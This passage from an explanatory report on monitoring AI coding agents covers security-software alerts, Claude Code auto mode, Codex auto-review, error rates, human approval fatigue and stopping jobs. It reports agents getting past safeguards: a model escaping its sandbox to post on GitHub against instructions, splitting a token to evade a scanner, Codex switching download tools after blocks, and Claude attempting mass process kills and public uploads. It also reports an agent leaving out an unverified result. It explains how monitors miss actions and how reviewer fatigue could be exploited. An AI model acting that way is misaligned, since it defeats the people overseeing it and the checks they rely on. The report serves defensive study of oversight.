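| Two, with a correlation of 0.1 | 3,252 | 91 |

The five analysts could handle only the second case. If the monitor sends them more alerts than they can read, it should send the most suspicious ones first. The operator should count unread real alerts as misses when reporting the monitor's detection rate.

Reviewers who have enough time may still miss real alerts. In the second case, about 93 per cent of alerts are false. That is between the 86 per cent at which Layman and Roden found no clear loss of detection and the 99 per cent at which Sawyer and Hancock found one. An operator can measure detection by mixing in staged alerts with known answers, then send fewer alerts if reviewers start to miss the staged ones. Where real misconduct is very rare, the staged alerts would also give reviewers some practice at recognising it.

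The team also needs time to act on what it finds. The second case produces about seven real alerts a day. If investigating and repairing the damage from each takes one person two days, the operator needs 14 more people, nearly five times as many as it needs to read the alerts. Grouping alerts could reduce the number of people needed, because agents that run on the same model may repeat the same mistake, and a single change to their instructions or permissions might stop all of them. But a reviewer or program that wrongly closed a group would dismiss every real alert in it.

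## Monitors that watch AI coding agents at work

Ordinary security software already watches AI coding agents, because they run on computers it protects. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers one week in June 2026, when the security company's customers were running agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor on Windows machines. The company's intrusion detector compares what programs do with rules written to catch attackers, and it silently records some matches and blocks others.

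"Credential access" rules, which guard against the theft of passwords and similar secrets, made up 56.2 per cent of the blocking matches, counted by the number of machines affected. "Execution" rules, which guard against malicious code, made up 28.8 per cent. Most of the silent matches came from rules that look for attempts to evade detection (38.5 per cent) or contact an attacker's server (34.0 per cent), because agents often open network connections and start other programs.

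### A download that looked like an attack

In one case, Codex tried to download the programming language Python from its official website. It used certutil, a Windows tool for managing security certificates that can also download files. Intruders often use certutil to download files because it is already on the computer, so they don't have to bring in a suspicious program. A Sophos rule blocked the download.

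A second later, Codex tried again with a different destination for the file. About ten minutes after that, it tried several more variations and then switched to bitsadmin, another built-in tool that can download files. A different rule blocked that too. According to Sophos, switching methods after a block used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple malicious script, but harmless agents now do it routinely.

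Other cases were harder to judge. GStack, a popular add-on for coding agents, decrypts sensitive browser data when an agent uses the browser. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless but thinks the rule should still block it, since password thieves do the same. Cursor tried to put a script in the Windows startup folder, as malware often does to survive a restart. Sophos couldn't confirm what the script was for.

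Sophos published only percentages, not the number of machines or harmless actions, so readers can't calculate a false-positive rate. One or two popular tools may also account for much of the total, since the rule that GStack triggers produced 42.6 per cent of the credential blocks. Sophos describes the data as a first pass.

Exempting everything a known agent does would prevent these alerts, but it would also exempt an attacker who hijacked the agent. Sophos recommends adjusting some rules for known agents and leaving others unchanged, because some actions are risky whoever takes them.

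### How a model approves an action

The Sophos rules don't take into account what the user asked for, but a monitor built into the agent's own software can. Claude Code and Codex used to ask the user to approve risky actions, and both now have a mode in which a separate model decides instead.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a software project. The agent lists the branches on the shared server and issues a command to delete some of them. Before the command runs, the software checks it in this order:

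1. It allows actions on a fixed list of harmless ones, such as reading a file, and actions that the user's own narrow rules permit.
2. It allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can review and reverse them later.
3. It sends everything else to a classifier, a model that first gives a one-word verdict and has instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If that verdict is to block, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning in writing. It compares the action with more than 20 blocking rules and a list of exceptions, then decides whether the user authorised it.

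In this case the classifier would block the command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The agent then receives the reason for the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person, or ends the process if nobody is present.

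The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the output of the agent's commands because it might contain an attacker's instructions. One drawback is that if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or invented it.

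When Anthropic also showed the classifier the explanations and outputs, it got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When Anthropic showed it only the commands, it had the fewest misses but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Monitoring the agent's chain of thought could complement this design, because it might catch a harmless-looking action with a harmful purpose. A classifier that ignores the reasoning can still catch an agent that hides its motives, if the action itself breaks a rule.

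Codex relies more on a sandbox, which limits where the agent can write and whether it can use the network. According to OpenAI's documentation, the agent works freely inside the sandbox and requests approval to do anything outside it. A separate reviewing agent approves or refuses the request and gives its reasons. If it refuses, the main agent has to find a safer method or ask the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates automatic review with 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under the old system, all 720 would have interrupted someone.

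The reviewer never sees the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues therefore say the reviewer shouldn't count as protection against a scheming model, which could do harm inside the sandbox or write a request that looks innocent.

### Published error rates

Both companies have published tests of these monitors. Several concern overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but does more than the user authorised.

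| Monitor | Test | Sample | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | Employees' ordinary actions | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Claude Code auto mode | Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% missed |
| Claude Code auto mode | Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Codex auto-review | Requests that users had approved | Not given | 0.9% refused |
| Codex auto-review | Invented overeager actions | Not given | 9.7% missed |
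| Codex auto-review | Invented attempts to hijack the agent | Not given | 0.7% missed |

The 17 per cent figure is the most relevant to everyday use because it comes from actions agents really attempted. With only 52 cases, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

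Anthropic also published results for the classifier's quick first check, which wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of overeager ones. The slower second check repeated only about one in 20 of the false alerts, but it also allowed about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first check had caught. Both checks use the same model and nearly the same instructions, so here a second look removed most false alerts without an independent monitor.

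A false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent would still be far too high if a person had to read every alert. At the earlier hypothetical base rate of one harmful action in a million, only about one block in 4,800 would be correct. Anthropic can tolerate this because a wrong block usually just forces the agent to try something else.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that at Gusto, a company using auto mode, about 10 per cent of sessions include a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one wrong block. We can't tell how much harm the blocks prevented without knowing how many were justified.

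The 0.9 per cent for Codex only approximates a false-positive rate, because every request that a user approved was counted as harmless, and users may have approved some they should have refused. The 0.7 per cent miss rate covers only attacks that run an outsider's code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and tampering with data, the miss rate rose to 9.8 per cent, though they consider most of the extra misses minor.

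Auto mode did much worse in an outside test. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 81 per cent of the risky actions in 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios about managing servers and software. These scenarios are harder than ordinary work, so the figure doesn't estimate everyday performance. But many of the misses were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without running the classifier, so a better classifier would not catch them.

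Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, tried 72 ways of hijacking agents through the material they read, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Even without auto mode, only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's newest models, so the models themselves provided nearly all the protection. The results for Codex are better evidence that a reviewer helps, because attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19 per cent of the time with full access and 5.8 per cent with auto-review.

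### What people catch when they approve actions

Anthropic first reported that users approved 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97 per cent. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem to think harder about a plan than about a single command.

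Many users avoid approval requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python". An agent can do almost anything with a Python program, so this rule removes most of the protection that approval is supposed to give. OpenAI says it designed its automatic code reviewer to raise fewer false alarms, even if it misses more problems, because people bypass a safeguard that is slow or noisy.

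To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

Of the 116 commands that auto mode had allowed, the testers caught six. If both had checked every command and either could block it, the detection rate would have risen only from 89 per cent to just under 90. Human approval therefore added very little as a backup, at least when people had to review every request.

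Detection also fell as the sessions went on. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This is more direct evidence of fatigue than the experiments on security analysts. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, refusals may have fallen because people who click through requests quickly were more likely to reach the fiftieth.

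The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own files were at risk. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how many harmless ones the testers or auto mode would have refused.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The safety systems may also have flagged different kinds of session in each group.

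### A model of tired reviewers

If reviewers get worse with every request, an operator might catch more harm by sending them fewer requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) makes this argument using 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many of them deliberately ambiguous or disguised. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block.

Three reviewers then labelled the same actions, with an agreement of 0.52 on a scale called Fleiss' kappa:

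kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means the reviewers agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree. The reviewers were language models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict person, so the score doesn't measure how much people disagree. The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how much risk to accept, which an operator could partly settle by writing a clearer policy.

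Turan also had a language model give each action a risk score. No threshold worked well on these cases. To avoid missing any dangerous action, the monitor had to send nearly every safe one to a person too.

The agreement and the risk scores were measured, but the fatigue was assumed. A simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20 per cent. For a reviewer whose mistakes begin after 25 reviews, the chance is 60 per cent on the forty-fifth.

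| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, more dangerous actions get through when the reviewer is sent all the actions than when the reviewer is sent about two-thirds of them. The simulation also suggests that an attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue. If the monitor escalates 88 per cent of routine actions, 50 harmless actions are enough to give a malicious one a 40 per cent chance of approval. If it escalates 26 per cent, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer makes any mistakes.

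Turan acknowledges that the main result follows from the assumed fatigue and has not been tested on people. The result also depends on the order of the reviews. If the reviewer saw the most suspicious actions first, adding less suspicious ones at the end could not make the simulated results worse, because an action that nobody reviews always goes ahead. A team reading a queue of alerts can sort them this way. Someone approving actions one at a time usually can't, because the agent is waiting for an answer.

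Anthropic's experiment supports the idea that reviewers get worse, but its testers were unreliable from the start, catching only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on. If people behave the same way at work, sending them fewer requests might keep detection nearer to 17 per cent than 5, still far below auto mode's 89 per cent.

### Monitoring inside the laboratories

AI companies also monitor the agents their own staff use, which may have access to valuable systems and even to the monitors' code. According to IT Brief UK's summary of a report OpenAI published in March 2026, the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. The latest version of its monitor reviewed each session within 30 minutes of the session ending, rated its severity and alerted staff who could investigate. No real session received the highest severity rating.

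If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, and the monitor would have caught every such case, the true rate was probably below one in six million. But it's hard to establish a detection rate for a kind of event that has never been observed. The result also applies only to the models of that period.

A newer model soon behaved differently. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for long periods. For one task, staff told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. But the task came from a public benchmark whose instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub.

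In another task, a scanner blocked the model's command because it contained an access token, a kind of password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and had the program rejoin them when it ran. Ptacek and Newsham had used much the same trick in 1998 to get an attack past network detectors. The model described what it was doing in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, so a monitor that read either would have had strong evidence of the evasion.

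OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops. If the session seems likely to cross a limit, the monitor can pause it and alert the user, who can resume it if the alert was false. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

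OpenAI gives no counts for this test, so we can't calculate a detection rate. The severity ratings may depend partly on luck. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out before it ran. The monitor would presumably have missed the command even if it had worked.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring to all training and testing in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools, and to all use of its Astra model to generate output. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it covers.

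Most confirmed cases have been published as individual examples. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, accompanied six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode blocked while its own staff were using it. In one, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (small units of computing work) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In another, it failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead.

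These examples show that the monitors sometimes prevent real damage, but not how precise the alerts are or how many similar cases went unnoticed. Measuring those would require counts of all the alerts and regular checks of sessions that raised none. OpenAI says its methods for evaluating its monitors include audits of current internal traffic, recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

### Halting a job within 35 seconds

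A monitor that finds a problem also needs a reliable way to stop the agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training to release. One of them is a central system, called Control Room, that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system is connected to every research job in which a model generates output, including training and evaluation.

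The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

The 35 seconds begin when someone, or an automatic rule, decides to intervene. The total delay is longer:

total delay = time to detect + time to decide + time to halt

Halting an agent faster makes no difference if the monitor reviews the session half an hour after it ends. If the monitor reads the session as it happens, most of the delay may come from a person deciding what to do. A monitor and a person could have stopped the model that spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox in time, if the monitor had detected the search within the first 50 minutes and the person had decided within the next five.

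An agent that already has the access it needs can do a lot in the thirty-five seconds before a halt takes effect. In the Sophos case, Codex switched from one download tool to another in three seconds. At that speed, an agent could issue about a dozen commands before it was halted. Stopping a model's output also doesn't necessarily stop programs the model has already started. Halting is therefore a useful addition to checking risky actions before they run, but it can't replace those checks.

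OpenAI designed Control Room to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop model output if Control Room itself fails. This should limit the harm from a stall like Mayhem's. But a fault in this one central system could interrupt all of the company's research at once. A company might accept that risk for experimental models, but it would be harder to justify for an agent running a hospital's appointment system, where an interruption could itself cause harm.

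### Giving monitors better evidence

Many of the errors in this section happened because the monitor lacked a relevant fact. For example, sending code to a shared project may be routine if the project is private and a leak if it is public, but the command can look the same in both cases. Anthropic's software now checks whether the destination is public before the classifier decides. Before commands that could discard unsaved work, it also shows the classifier what would be lost.

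Anthropic made these changes during a two-week trial with Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety. Apollo inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared with Anthropic some of the attacks that auto mode had missed. After the changes, Apollo tested auto mode on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those that the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

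The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that the changes did more than help the classifier recognise particular examples. But Anthropic gave the classifier both new facts and new rules for handling data, so we don't know how much each contributed. Anthropic also doesn't report how the changes affected false alerts.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether monitors do better when a program organises the evidence first. Their monitors look for decisions that a user would want to check, which need not be harmful. Three sets of 100 examples test different versions of this task:

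- In SpecGAP, the researchers removed requirements from a project's instructions, and the monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the remaining instructions don't mention.
- In SilentSwap, they made five changes to each project that contradict its instructions but still pass its existing tests.
- In FeedbackTrace, the monitor reads a real session up to the point where the user objected to something, and has to identify the decision that caused the objection.

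The organising program uses no language model. For a session, it groups each user request with the agent's actions and the responses to those actions. It also keeps a reference to the original record and separates the current task from earlier ones. For a software project, it links related pieces of code and selects those that match the instructions. The monitor then reads the organised version instead of the original.

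Sun and colleagues tried this with eight language models. The table shows averages of their published scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | What the monitor had to do | Original material | Organised evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Identify the missing requirements | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| SpecGAP | Find the relevant code | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| SilentSwap | Find the changed code | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| SilentSwap | Explain the change | 0.41 | 0.44 |
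| FeedbackTrace | Identify the decision | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| FeedbackTrace | Cite at least one correct piece of evidence | 0.51 | 0.56 |

Organising the evidence helped monitors find the right place more than it helped them understand what they found. In SilentSwap, the score for finding the changed code rose by 0.15, but the score for explaining the change rose by only 0.03. Even with organised evidence, the average monitor cited a correct piece of evidence in only 56 of the 100 real sessions.

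Long records made the task harder. Three of the models cited correct evidence in 67 per cent of the shortest third of real sessions, but in only 42 per cent of the longest third. Organising the evidence raised the figure for the longest third to about 53 per cent. The earlier calculation about judging whole sessions was based on the assumption that a monitor could keep the same error rates on much longer text, and these results suggest that it often can't.

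A monitor that checks a finished piece of work needs the output of the agent's commands to compare what the agent claimed with what happened. Anthropic found that its auto mode classifier did better without that output, but the classifier has a different job. It has to decide quickly whether one command is dangerous, and much of the record could distract or mislead it.

One of five demonstrations with Codex shows the difference. Codex's tests of a connection to an online service had passed, but the records contained only a stored response from an earlier request. The monitor flagged that nobody had yet confirmed the live connection worked. Without the monitor, Codex did not mention this. As with the earlier proof-backed alerts, the user could check the monitor's claim against the record.

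Every example scored in the table, like all five demonstrations, contained something for the monitor to find. The scores therefore can't show the false-positive rate for sessions where the user has nothing to check. Most real sessions may be like that, and a monitor that interrupted many of them would add to the requests that users already approve without reading.
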